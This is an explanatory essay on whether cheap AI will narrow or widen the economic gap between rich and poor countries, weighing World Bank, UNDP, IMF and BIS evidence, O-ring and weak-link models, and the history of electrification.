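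Some indirect evidence suggests that owners are gaining at workers' expense. Workers' share of income tends to fall in European regions that produce more AI patents, according to research cited by the World Bank, though patents measure AI invention rather than use. One large online platform for freelancers reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in work that AI can easily do. Other studies found that AI had no measurable effect on outsourcing, or suggested that AI could increase it.

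The reply is weaker where nobody was doing the work before. The Bank contrasts customer-service workers in India, whose tasks AI was taking over, with maize farmers in Kenya, who got advice from a chatbot that they had previously received only on occasional visits from extension officers. A farmer who never had an adviser puts nobody out of work by using a chatbot, and he may be better off even if its owner takes most of the value. Open-weight models also limit what owners can charge, because users can switch to them. That protection may be weakening, because the share of notable new models that developers release openly has been falling since 2020.

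### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank's press release makes the "decade" conditional on governments acting quickly to close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. This is a lot to ask, because poor countries have been trying to close those gaps for decades.

The Bank recommends that they start by adopting existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later, if at all, build their own frontier models. It expects the biggest benefits to come from adapting. One medical AI tool recommended too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it had learned norms from rich countries' data. Adapting a tool can be fairly cheap. Buenos Aires improved its public chatbot by linking it to information on more than 1,300 government procedures. Building a model is much harder. India's Sarvam AI had more than 4,000 advanced chips for six months to develop its models.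 Of the world's 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by June 2026.

The World Bank also doubts that countries can leapfrog with AI as they did with mobile phones, because AI needs electricity, devices and usually the internet. Small AI gets around some of these shortages, but the Bank accepts that tools can do less when they are designed around what poor places already have.

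The World Bank acknowledges that definitive proof that AI is speeding up growth, creating more and better jobs or improving public services at scale "is hard to find". Its background review of AI in health care covered 9,762 studies, of which only 57 tested tools for front-line care with real patients and staff in poorly resourced settings. Only 17 gave causal evidence of an effect on health, quality of care or efficiency. Chatbots have been in wide use for only four years, so the lack of evidence at scale does not count heavily against the Bank's case. But the case therefore rests mainly on reasoning about scarcity and on small pilots, many of which never expand.

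## The case that cheap AI widens the gap

The World Bank's optimism depends on electricity, internet connections, skills and working institutions, and rich countries already have more of all four. People who expect AI to widen the gap therefore think an office in London will get far more out of the technology than a farmer in Kenya, though they accept that the farmer may get useful advice from a chatbot.

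*The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report on Asia and the Pacific, makes this case. The title refers to the 19th century, when industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest. UNDP fears a repeat because poor countries are slow to adopt AI and vulnerable to the disruption it causes. According to UNDP's overview of the report, two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, compared with about one in 20 in many poor ones. Developing countries have more than 80 per cent of the world's people but not quite 70 per cent of its AI users. Workers in India are vulnerable because about 88 per cent of jobs there are informal, so most people who lose one have little protection.

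The historical parallel is loose. A companion article, UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), says there was almost no income gap between regions in 1800, whereas Gill says Britain was four times as rich as India when industrialisation began. UNDP also varies in how confidently it predicts divergence. Philip Schellekens, its chief economist for the region, told reporters that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025), but the overview calls divergence avoidable if countries invest in people, connections and regulation.

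### Equal tools, unequal gains

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama helped start a Microsoft research lab in India, where he ran or oversaw more than 50 projects that used digital technology to help poor communities. He told Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*, that most succeeded as research but changed nothing in the real world. He concluded that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions that people and institutions already have.

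Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village each have 24 hours to raise money for charity, using only a computer with an internet connection. Although their computers are identical, the researcher will raise more because of her education, contacts and confidence.

Toyama thinks technology favours the better-off in three ways. They can afford more of it, and companies design it for customers who can pay. The better-off also have more skill and better connections, so they get more from the same tool. And they are more likely to use it to get ahead, because people whose efforts have rarely changed their lives have less reason to try.

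Much of Toyama's evidence comes from telecentres, the internet cafés that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages to speed up development. One in south India let a farmer consult a university expert by video and save an okra crop worth over $100 to him. But most telecentres could not cover their running costs, and many closed within months or years. The successful ones nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them. Seliger (2015), in *Geek Heresy*, quotes Toyama's later view that technology "isn't a bridge, but a jack", meaning that it pushes the two sides further apart. Toyama sees AI as "no exception", according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Toyama* (2023).

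Amplification alone, however, widens only the absolute gap. If AI doubles the output of both a small workshop and a large factory, the difference between their outputs also doubles, but the ratio stays the same. Toyama makes the stronger claim that the rich get "proportionately richer", which requires AI to multiply the factory's output by more than the workshop's.

Trials of AI at work often find the opposite. In *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) report productivity gains of 21 to 67 per cent for junior software developers and 7 to 26 per cent for senior ones. They caution that this levelling occurs within narrow tasks, and that AI may also reduce the number of entry-level jobs. The junior developers had also already trained and found work, so they were in a very different position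 from Toyama's farmer.

A trial that Mousa cites is closer to the conditions Toyama had in mind. Indian textile firms that received free, hands-on consulting slowly raised their productivity by 17 per cent, but most firms never adopted freely available practices on their own. Mousa concludes that AI can recommend a change but cannot give a firm the ability to carry it out. The trial also suggests that poorly managed firms can improve if somebody works alongside them, so it matters a great deal whether an AI agent can do what the consultants did.

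Toyama's critics point out that the skill a tool demands depends on its design. *Affirmative Action Engineering*, published in Boston Review, agrees that technology amplifies existing abilities, but notes that its author's three-year-old could find and play a game on an iPhone. It calls for engineers to build more tools for disadvantaged people. Telecentre customers had to know how to use a computer and, usually, how to read a European language. A voice service in Swahili requires neither, so the farmer's disadvantage should be smaller with AI than with telecentres.

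### Less office work to improve

Even if every worker used AI equally well, poor countries would gain less because fewer of their people do the work that AI helps with most. Mousa notes that about 57 per cent of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture and a third in services, compared with 3 and 74 per cent in high-income countries. In *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that the share of jobs highly exposed to AI is up to 60 per cent in advanced economies, 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries.

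This widens both gaps, but the effect on the relative gap may be modest. Suppose that AI makes exposed work 10 per cent more productive everywhere, and that exposed jobs produce as much as other jobs. Output rises by 6 per cent in the rich country and 2.6 per cent in the poor one. If the rich country started ten times as rich, it ends up about 10.3 times as rich.

Optimists reply that low exposure also spares poor countries from disruption, since they have fewer office jobs to lose. Mousa is right that having few jobs at risk does not help a country catch up. But Mousa also argues that disruption is how AI raises productivity, so a country that avoids it misses those gains. That is too strong, because a farmer who never had an adviser can gain from a chatbot without anyone losing work. According to the BIS bulletin, countries can also gain from AI they don't use, by importing goods and services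 that it has made cheaper.

Another reply is that making experts more productive matters more where they are scarce, because each one serves more people. Mousa accepts that this could greatly improve people's welfare but distinguishes welfare from economic growth. A poor country could therefore gain a great deal in health while falling further behind in income.

### Who owns the systems

If AI becomes able to work without human help, poor countries might not need office workers. Mousa thinks this would make matters worse, because the money would go to whoever owns the systems. By her figures, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and own all 50 of the top-ranked models. The largest cloud companies may spend about $690 billion on AI in a single year. Other countries import the service and pay economic rent, which is income above what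 a competitive market would allow.

The owners of AI companies can earn little from the poorest countries. Low-income countries produce 1.5 per cent of world output and the United States 25.1 per cent, according to the data that Cerutti and colleagues use. If low-income countries paid 1 per cent of their income to American AI companies, American income would rise by only about 0.06 per cent. The United States would gain far more by using AI itself and selling it to other rich countries, so cheaper AI would help poor users but barely reduce the absolute income gap.

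Foreign ownership of AI can also make a poor country poorer in absolute terms, although Mousa does not predict this. If the furniture workshop replaces its $100-a-month accountant with a $90-a-month agent from a foreign provider, the country loses $90 a month until the accountant finds other work.

Grigorian argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt leaves developing countries little room for costly AI industrial policies, but that they can still adopt the technology.

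### Losing the export ladder

Export factories moved many people from farming into more productive work, and call centres and IT services later brought export growth to India and the Philippines. *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, warns that AI could close both routes. Its other two reasons are that rich countries are better equipped to use AI, and that poor countries have weaker safety nets and less money to retrain people who lose their jobs. The post is part of a UNDP project, so it does not independently support the UNDP report.

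Low wages protect some jobs from automation, such as those of shop cashiers, but protect export jobs less. Suppose answering a customer's call costs an American company $5 in Ohio, $1.50 in Manila and 30 cents with AI. The company used to send this work to Manila because wages were lower there, but once AI costs less than workers in either place, it can bring the work home.

This may already be happening. The BIS bulletin cites early evidence of harm to call centres and other outsourced services in India and the Philippines, though the research on outsourcing that the World Bank reviewed was mixed. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate that automation could eliminate up to 60 per cent of garment jobs in Bangladesh by 2030. That figure covers robots as well as AI, and the post does not give the method behind it.

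Exchange rates could also widen the gap. In Cerutti and colleagues' model, AI makes local services such as health care and education cheaper in rich countries, and their currencies lose value in real terms. Rich countries' exports then become more competitive against those of poor countries.

Of these mechanisms, the loss of export work is the most likely to leave a country worse off than it would have been without AI. It would first hurt countries that already sell services or clothing abroad, many of which are among the more successful developing economies. The poorest countries would lose a way to grow that they have not yet used, and that loss would be hard to detect because it would consist of growth that never happened.

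### Putting numbers on the gap

Cerutti and colleagues estimated the gap with the IMF's model of the world economy. They first gave each region a gain in productivity:

gain = benchmark gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could strongly affect. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Both are measured relative to a benchmark country. A region with full access to the technology that is half as exposed and half as prepared as the benchmark gets a quarter of the benchmark's productivity gain. The size of that gain is uncertain, so the model has a high case and a low case, in which American productivity rises over ten years by 4.3 per cent and 1.5 per cent respectively. For each case, the model calculated the effects on investment, trade and output.

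| Region | Extra output after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries, but the gap widens only slightly. A country 20 times as rich as another would become about 20.5 times as rich. The difference in gains is roughly a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. The World Bank expects developing economies to have a 2.9-point lead in growth without AI, so the difference would slow their catching up but not stop it. The lead shrinks far more in the Bank's most optimistic scenario, mainly because that scenario assumes AI has a much larger effect.

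When Cerutti and colleagues halved access for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, those countries' gains fell by about 1 percentage point, and the US gain grew to more than three times the gain of low-income countries. When they instead raised each country's preparedness to the best level in its group, the gap narrowed but did not close.

Cerutti and colleagues assume divergence in their equation. It multiplies the gain from AI by a country's preparedness, so a country with weak skills always gains less, as in Toyama's amplification thesis. Countries with weak skills might gain more if AI could stand in for the missing skills, but the equation does not allow for that. The forecast therefore estimates how large the gap would be if Toyama's thesis were true. It also leaves out rent, because the model has no foreign ownership.

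*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025), a BIS working paper, looked for this pattern in data from 56 economies and 16 industries. Between 2022 and 2023, industries more exposed to AI grew faster in better-prepared countries. For a given increase in preparedness, highly exposed industries gained about two percentage points more growth than the least exposed. The researchers combined this result with each country's mix of industries and estimated that the effect on growth was 0.6 percentage points higher in advanced economies, and 0.4 points higher in emerging ones, than in Cambodia, the lowest country.

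This is better evidence for amplification, but it covers a single year, when ChatGPT was new and few firms used it intensively. Anything else that favoured finance or information businesses in well-run countries that year could have produced the same pattern. The study also applies American exposure scores to every country, although a bank clerk in Bangladesh may do quite different work from one in the United States.

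The BIS bulletin projects that if AI adds 0.5 per cent a year to American productivity for a decade, output in advanced economies will rise by over 2 percentage points relative to emerging ones. If emerging economies halve their gap with the United States in AI preparedness, the difference falls below 1 point. On these assumptions, policy could remove more than half of the difference.

When a Stanford study predicted that AI would reduce wage inequality, Toyama dismissed it as "ultimately just a model" (Hindi, 2026, *Can artificial intelligence reduce wage inequality?*). The same caution applies to models that support his view.

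### What could reverse the widening

Falling prices and open-weight models would reduce rents and make AI easier to afford. Cerutti and colleagues see some hope in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced model with reportedly less computing power than its rivals. But they already assume in their main forecast that every country has full access to AI, and the United States still gains twice as much as low-income countries. Cheaper AI would also worsen the export problem by undercutting call-centre workers even further. A Philippine company could use an open-weight model to sell automated calls itself, but it would employ few people.

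Having little office work would be less of a disadvantage if AI improved physical work, for instance through cheap farm robots, though poor farmers would still have to pay for the machines. Amplification would be weaker if AI helped people with little training more than it helped experts.

Mousa argues that the gains from AI can stay unequal after access evens out, and that early users build up advantages while others wait for access. Mousa is replying to optimists who think the gap is temporary because new technologies usually reach the poor in the end.

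Slower progress at the frontier would also narrow the relative gap. In Nelson and Phelps's model, though, it would slow a follower's long-run growth too, so a poor country would end up closer to the leader but poorer than it would otherwise have been.

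## The case that the scarcest input decides

On the third view, the effect of cheap AI on a poor actor depends on whether advice is that actor's binding constraint. The optimists and the pessimists, by contrast, make predictions about poor actors in general.

Mousa, who expects the gap to widen, also gives examples that fit this third view. About 90 per cent of breast cancer patients in the United States survive for five years, compared with about 40 per cent in South Africa. AI can find a tumour on a scan, but Mousa doubts that earlier detection would close much of the survival gap where patients can't get chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Mousa also cites a review of randomised trials in which agricultural advisers often taught farmers something new, and sometimes changed how they farmed, but had inconsistent effects on yields and profits. Often the farmers had no credit to buy what the advisers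 recommended, or nowhere to sell a bigger harvest.

The theory behind this view is older than AI. It treats the tasks in a job separately, which Nelson and Phelps's model does not.

### When tasks multiply

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around this sort of failure. Leaving out machinery, it comes down to:

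output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one task, measured as the share of the product's full value that remains after it. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker ruins one item in twenty, or that every item loses 5 per cent of its value. Quantity cannot make up for quality in this model, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

Multiplication turns small differences in skill into large differences in output. Kremer cites a study of early 20th-century cotton mills in which one New England worker did as much work as nearly six Indian or Chinese workers using the same equipment. The workers themselves are unlikely to have differed that much, but modest differences at each task could multiply into a gap of that size.

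In an example with invented figures, a furniture order takes five tasks: design, pricing, sawing, joining and delivery. A workshop does each task at a quality of 0.5 and a factory at 0.9, so multiplying the five qualities gives outputs of 0.031 and 0.590. AI then takes over design and pricing for both, at a quality of 0.99.

| Case | Workshop | Factory | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
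| No AI | 0.031 | 0.590 | 19 | 0.56 |
| AI does two tasks for both | 0.123 | 0.714 | 6 | 0.59 |
| AI does two tasks, but only the factory can use it | 0.031 | 0.714 | 23 | 0.68 |
| AI does four tasks for both | 0.480 | 0.865 | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| AI does all five tasks for both | 0.951 | 0.951 | 1 | 0 |

With AI doing two tasks, the workshop's output nearly quadruples while the factory's rises by about a fifth. The relative gap shrinks greatly, but the absolute gap grows slightly because the workshop started from so little. In the third row, only skilled people can judge what the AI produces, so the workshop gets no use out of it and both gaps widen.

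If instead the worst task alone sets the outcome, the workshop's output is 0.5 and the factory's is 0.9, with or without AI. Neither gains because AI leaves the quality of sawing, joining and delivery unchanged.

The workshop in the table is bad at everything. Another workshop might saw, join and deliver as well as the factory but score only 0.5 on design and pricing. AI raises its output from 0.18 to 0.71, matching the factory's. A third workshop, good at design and pricing but bad at the manual tasks, only goes from 0.10 to 0.12. So the biggest gains go to actors who lack little besides advice, such as a capable nurse in a well-stocked clinic. These actors may be neither the poorest nor the richest.

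AI can do two of the five tasks in each of the three workshops, so all three have the same exposure to AI. That is a problem for forecasts like Cerutti and colleagues', which scale each country's gain by the share of its jobs that AI could affect. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) similarly argues that when tasks depend on one another, exposure measures that add them up one at a time overstate how many workers AI will displace. In its model, workers also spend the time AI frees on the tasks they still do. If the first workshop used that time to raise its three manual tasks from 0.5 to 0.6, its output would reach 0.21 instead of 0.12.

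The order of the tasks may matter as well. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that AI brings larger gains when the steps suited to it come next to each other, because a firm can then hand it the whole run, including some steps that a person would do better. An accountant's office has long runs of such steps, while in a village clinic they alternate with taking temperatures, drawing blood and handing out pills.

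### How weak is the weakest link?

Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A manual for making socks is not much use, Jones points out, if the firm can't import knitting machines, get thread and spare parts, rely on its electricity or find out who would buy the socks. Even a chatbot that could explain everything about making socks would be limited in the same way.

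A number in Jones's model sets how easily one input can replace another. Output equals the worst input at one extreme, the average in the middle, and the best input at the other extreme. If the furniture firms' output were the average of their five tasks, AI would raise the workshop from 0.50 to 0.70 and the factory from 0.90 to 0.94. If only the best task counted, both would reach 0.99.

Real production lies between these extremes, and Jones found that the effects of weak links were often smaller than expected because people find ways around a shortage. He also thinks rich countries have more ways to do this. A factory that loses power can start a generator, while a workshop without one has to stop work. The same shortage can therefore limit a poor firm's output more than a rich firm's.

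The evidence for these models is indirect. Kremer showed that the model fits broad patterns, such as rich countries having larger firms and making more complicated products. He did not measure the quality of individual tasks, and he accepted that each pattern could have other causes. He also thought that output probably responds to skill differently in different industries.

Economists disagree with AI developers about how long weak links will last. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to the American economy. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), that paper puts output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, while AI researchers and company heads expect a large effect within decades or even years. If the developers are right, what the last two rows of the table describe could happen soon, at least for work done on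 a computer. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, since breaking one link can do great damage, though an attacker's plan is also a chain of steps with its own weak links.

### Why nobody fixes the first bottleneck

Somebody should be able to make money by relieving a shortage that holds everything back if it is the only one, but when there are several, relieving just one can lose money. Suppose the first workshop, without AI, could make any of its five tasks perfect at a cost of 0.1, in the same units as output. Perfecting one task doubles output, but only from 0.031 to 0.063, so the investment loses money. Perfecting all five costs 0.5 and raises output by 0.97. The full set of improvements is profitable, but whoever invests first loses money unless others follow. If the other four tasks had already been at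 0.9, perfecting the fifth would have added 0.33, about ten times the gain from perfecting one task in the first workshop.

The same arithmetic affects how much people invest in their skills. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting across an economy cuts both output and the reward for getting better at any other task by 75 per cent. Workers therefore learn less, which lowers output further. The arithmetic also affects where skilled people work. Someone who can raise the quality of one task from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.26 to the output of a firm that does everything else at 0.9, but only 0.025 at a firm that does everything else at 0.5, so the better firm can easily outbid the worse one.

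Shortages in one industry also worsen shortages in others. Jones describes how a poor electricity supply raises costs for banks and builders, which makes it harder to finance and build the dams that would improve the supply. A broad improvement would compound in the same way. With his illustrative figures, doubling productivity everywhere raises output eightfold when the model includes what firms buy from one another, compared with 2.8-fold when it doesn't.

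### Does a useful technology call forth what it needs?

Mousa argues that the value of AI may not lead governments and investors to build power stations, even where lack of power is what stops people using AI. Mousa's reason is that shortages tend to come together, so fixing one yields little and investors hold back. Electricity itself has been useful for 140 years, yet about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still don't have it.

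The invented workshop shows that the reply can be right. After AI takes over design and pricing, perfecting one more task adds 0.12 to output, more than its cost of 0.1, so an investment that made no sense before AI is now worthwhile. At a cost of 0.15, it still would not be. Under the rule in which the worst task sets the result, perfecting one of the three manual tasks adds nothing until the workshop has improved the others too. So AI can attract the inputs it needs, but mainly where it has already brought somebody close to success.

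Whoever pays for the missing input has to earn the money back. Phone companies can charge for calls and data, which helps explain why networks now reach most Africans. Kremer doubted that markets would remove bottlenecks in public goods such as policing, roads, water and electricity. Large firms sometimes supply these things themselves. When McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, the company arranged its own production. A workshop with six employees can't do that, so even where a technology attracts investment in the inputs it needs, firms that already have money may benefit first.

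About half of the region's people do have power, so Mousa's electricity example shows only that usefulness is not enough by itself, not that it has no effect. In *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017) point out that Tanzania's economy grew by more than 7 per cent a year for several years when only 24 per cent of its people had electricity. They add that growth raises demand for power, so a shortage may be a result of growth as well as an obstacle to it.

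### Finding the scarcest input in advance

A serious weakness of this view is that it can explain any outcome and therefore predicts nothing. If a farming chatbot raises harvests, supporters of the view can say that advice was the scarcest input, and if it doesn't, they can say that something else was.

In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) try to identify binding constraints beforehand, because governments had worked through long lists of reforms and got little growth. They first ask whether investment is low because finance is expensive or because returns are poor. If returns are poor, either the country lacks things that make investment productive, such as skills and roads, or investors expect to lose the proceeds to taxes, crime or corruption. At each branch, the economist looks for evidence that rules one side out.

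Prices are the main evidence, since people pay a lot for what they are short of. Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings and little schooling, so their lists of shortages would look similar. But Brazil paid very high interest rates and had borrowed abroad up to its limit, while Salvadoran banks had more money than local firms wanted to borrow. When Salvadorans working abroad sent home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment hardly changed. The returns to schooling were among the highest in Latin America in Brazil, but below the regional average in El Salvador. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that lack of education was not a main cause of El Salvador's slow growth, although it might have contributed in Brazil.

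A binding constraint can also change. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues think the country's weak institutions mattered more as the economy grew. A clinic that solves its shortage of advice may likewise be held back by a shortage of drugs.

Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, set out four signs that a shortage of skill is binding, and all four would work for advice:

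- People pay a high price for it. Farmers who can barely afford seed still pay an agronomist.
- Results improved when more of it became available in the past.
- People go to great lengths to get round the shortage, for instance by travelling a day to see a doctor.
- Activities that need a lot of it are rare nearby, while those that need little of it do well.

The second sign is probably the most useful for judging whether AI will help, because governments and charities have been sending human advisers to farmers for decades. Where good advisers did not raise harvests, a chatbot giving the same advice probably won't either. A chatbot might still do better than an adviser who came once a year, since farmers can ask it a question on the day a pest appears.

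Even good evidence can be hard to interpret. In Santos and Hani's comparison, Ghana had more schooling than Thailand, yet incomes boomed in Thailand and stagnated in Ghana. Schooling may not have been what Ghana lacked. But they also cite a study of ten developing countries. In six of them, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. Students may have spent years in class without gaining skills. A trial in which AI made no difference is ambiguous in the same way, because the tool may have given bad advice, or it may have given good advice when people lacked something else.

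The record of growth diagnostics is mixed. McCulloch and Zileviciute reviewed 55 studies that used the method, and more than 40 per cent named electricity as a binding constraint. They also found that high electricity prices were not a reliable sign of a binding constraint, and they cite critics who say the method is so flexible that the answer depends on the analyst's approach. Mercer-Blackman writes in *Constraints to growth* that development banks seldom get clear priorities from it, because they can show that almost any problem is a major constraint in some context. A prediction written down with its reasons before the AI arrives could at least be proved wrong.

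### Where the three views part

Optimists expect cheap AI to lead to deep use, while pessimists expect rich users to stay far ahead. On the scarcest-input view, people will use AI heavily only for problems where they can act on the answer.

Pessimists and optimists also disagree about who gains most when AI needs other inputs. Pessimists think it is people who already have those inputs, while optimists think it is people who had no expert before. Both can be right about the invented furniture makers, depending on whether they measure the difference in output or the ratio, and on whether the workshop can use the AI at all.

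The largest disagreement is over whether AI can replace institutions, capital or tacit skill. The more of these it can replace, the further the workshop moves down the table, towards the row where it matches the factory. If it can replace none of them, the workshop gets better designs and prices but still saws, joins and delivers at 0.5.

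## Electricity: why connection did not bring quick gains

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people can use in many kinds of work, keep improving and combine with other inventions. They often put AI in the same class. Electricity has been around long enough for researchers to study its effects, and at first it often did much less than the people who paid for it had hoped.

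### Arrival and use over two centuries

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separately estimates the adoption lag and the intensity of use for 25 technologies, from cotton-spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries.

Their method relies on the shape of a technology's growth. Suppose a country's telephone lines, relative to its national income, climb steeply at first and then more slowly. If a second country follows the same curve 30 years later, its adoption lag is 30 years longer. If a third country starts at the same time as the first but always has half as many lines relative to income, it has the same lag and half the intensity of use. How quickly the curve flattens shows how long ago the technology arrived, so the method works without the date of the first telephone. Because the measure is relative to income, a country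 with half the income and half the telephones of another counts as using them just as intensively.

Comin and Mestieri compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although Japan is among them, with the rest of the world. Their trend lines imply these averages for a technology invented in 1820 and one invented in 1983, the date they give for the internet:

| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
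|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag, other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, as a share of the Western level | 55% | 24% |

New technologies now reach poorer countries almost as soon as they reach rich ones, but the gap in how much people use them has widened. Averaged over all countries, the estimated adoption lag was 110 years for steam and motor ships, 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. The trend in use fits the data much less closely than the trend in lags, and explains only about a tenth of the variation outside the West.

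Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth. Western countries were 1.9 times as rich as the others in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. Differences in the arrival and use of technology account for about 75 per cent of that widening. Adoption lags explain roughly half of the model's 19th-century divergence. In the 20th century the lags shrank, which helped poorer countries, but the gap in use grew enough to outweigh this. If the relative intensity of use had stayed at its early level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been about the same as in 1820.

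The measure of intensity combines everything that holds a technology back once it has arrived, such as too few roads for cars, scarce credit or a tax that protects an older industry. It shows how much the shortfall in use mattered, but not why use diverged. Identifying the causes requires studies of particular technologies.

AI seems to fit the pattern so far, with a short lag in adoption and shallow use. The World Bank surveyed small firms in six developing economies and found that one in five already uses chatbots, only modestly below the American share. These firms use them mostly to search for information, write and translate.

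### Why American factories waited nearly forty years

The United States was among the first countries to have electricity, but the benefits took a long time to arrive. In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. According to the History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

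A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so everything moved at the same speed. Owners built factories several floors high to keep the machines close to the engine, and placed each machine where a shaft could reach it, even if materials then had to travel back and forth between floors.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how owners of early electric factories added motors to their existing equipment in a system called group drive, in which each motor turned a section of shafting that served several machines. This saved some energy but left the building and the flow of work largely unchanged.

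The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could have a single storey and lighter walls. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and rarely doubled back. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise concluded that electricity contributed more by raising output from the same capital and labour than by saving energy.

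Owners had good reasons to wait. Many had steam-era factories that still worked, and tearing them down to save some belting would have lost money. Electricity from central power stations also did not become much cheaper until about 1914 to 1917, after political changes freed utilities from town governments and let them build regional networks. Electric motors supplied just over half of manufacturing's power in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

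In the roughly three decades before the end of the First World War, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright take the breadth of the surge as evidence of a common cause, since separate inventions would have helped some industries and missed others.

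Expensive labour was another common cause of the surge. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States before the First World War, but the war and then new laws ended this. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly pay was 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers for longer. David and Wright think that expensive labour and electric factories reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much of the surge electricity would have produced alone.

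### What a connection was worth in rural Kenya

Kenya's government spent heavily on bringing power lines to villages, but most people living near the lines did not connect. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) covers 150 communities in western Kenya, each served by its own transformer. Within 600 metres of the transformers, 94.5 per cent of households had no connection. Nearly all of them blamed the price, which was $398 in a region where most people had incomes below $1,000 a year.

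The researchers worked with Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority to randomly choose 75 of the 150 communities and offer some households there a cheaper connection for eight weeks. The price stayed the same in the other 75.

| Price of a connection | Households that connected |
|---|---|
| $398 (usual price) | 1.3% |
| $284 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 23.7% |
| Free | nearly all |

The government had predicted much higher demand at $171, and later chose that price for a programme meant to connect four million households.

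Lee and colleagues added up what households at each point on this scale would pay and estimated the average value of a connection at $147. Supplying one cost $739, even if everybody in the community connected at once and shared the cost of the poles and wires. Households therefore valued a connection at about a fifth of its cost.

Lee and colleagues returned about 16 and 32 months after the connections. Newly connected homes were using so little electricity that their monthly bills had risen by only about $2. The researchers found no detectable change in what families owned or consumed, in their health or in their children's test scores. On an index of economic results, the effect was 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much households typically differ from one another), and the margin of error makes a gain above about 0.14 unlikely. People said they were more satisfied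 with their lives, though some may have said so to please the interviewers.

### Larger villages gained more

India's national electrification programme, launched in 2005, covered more than 400,000 villages and aimed to supply shops, irrigation pumps and small industries as well as homes. In its first phase, a village qualified only if it had a neighbourhood of at least 300 people. In *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, Burlig and Preonas (2024) evaluated the programme by comparing villages just above that threshold with villages just below it. They also compared districts funded in the first phase with districts that had to wait, which let them study larger villages.

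The programme connected about one in seven of the rural households without power in first-phase districts. But after three to five years, there was no sign that people's spending, a common measure of living standards in poor countries, had risen. In villages near the 300-person line, Burlig and Preonas could rule out an increase of more than 2 per cent.

Because many households still had no power, they also estimated what connecting everybody would do. In small villages, the estimated effect on spending was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and they could rule out gains above about 30 per cent. In larger villages, with a median population of about 2,000, they estimated that spending would roughly double. Comparing benefits with costs over 20 years, they found an annual return of zero in a village of 300 people, 13 per cent in one of 1,000 and 33 per cent in one of 2,000.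 A common benchmark for a worthwhile public investment is 10 to 12 per cent.

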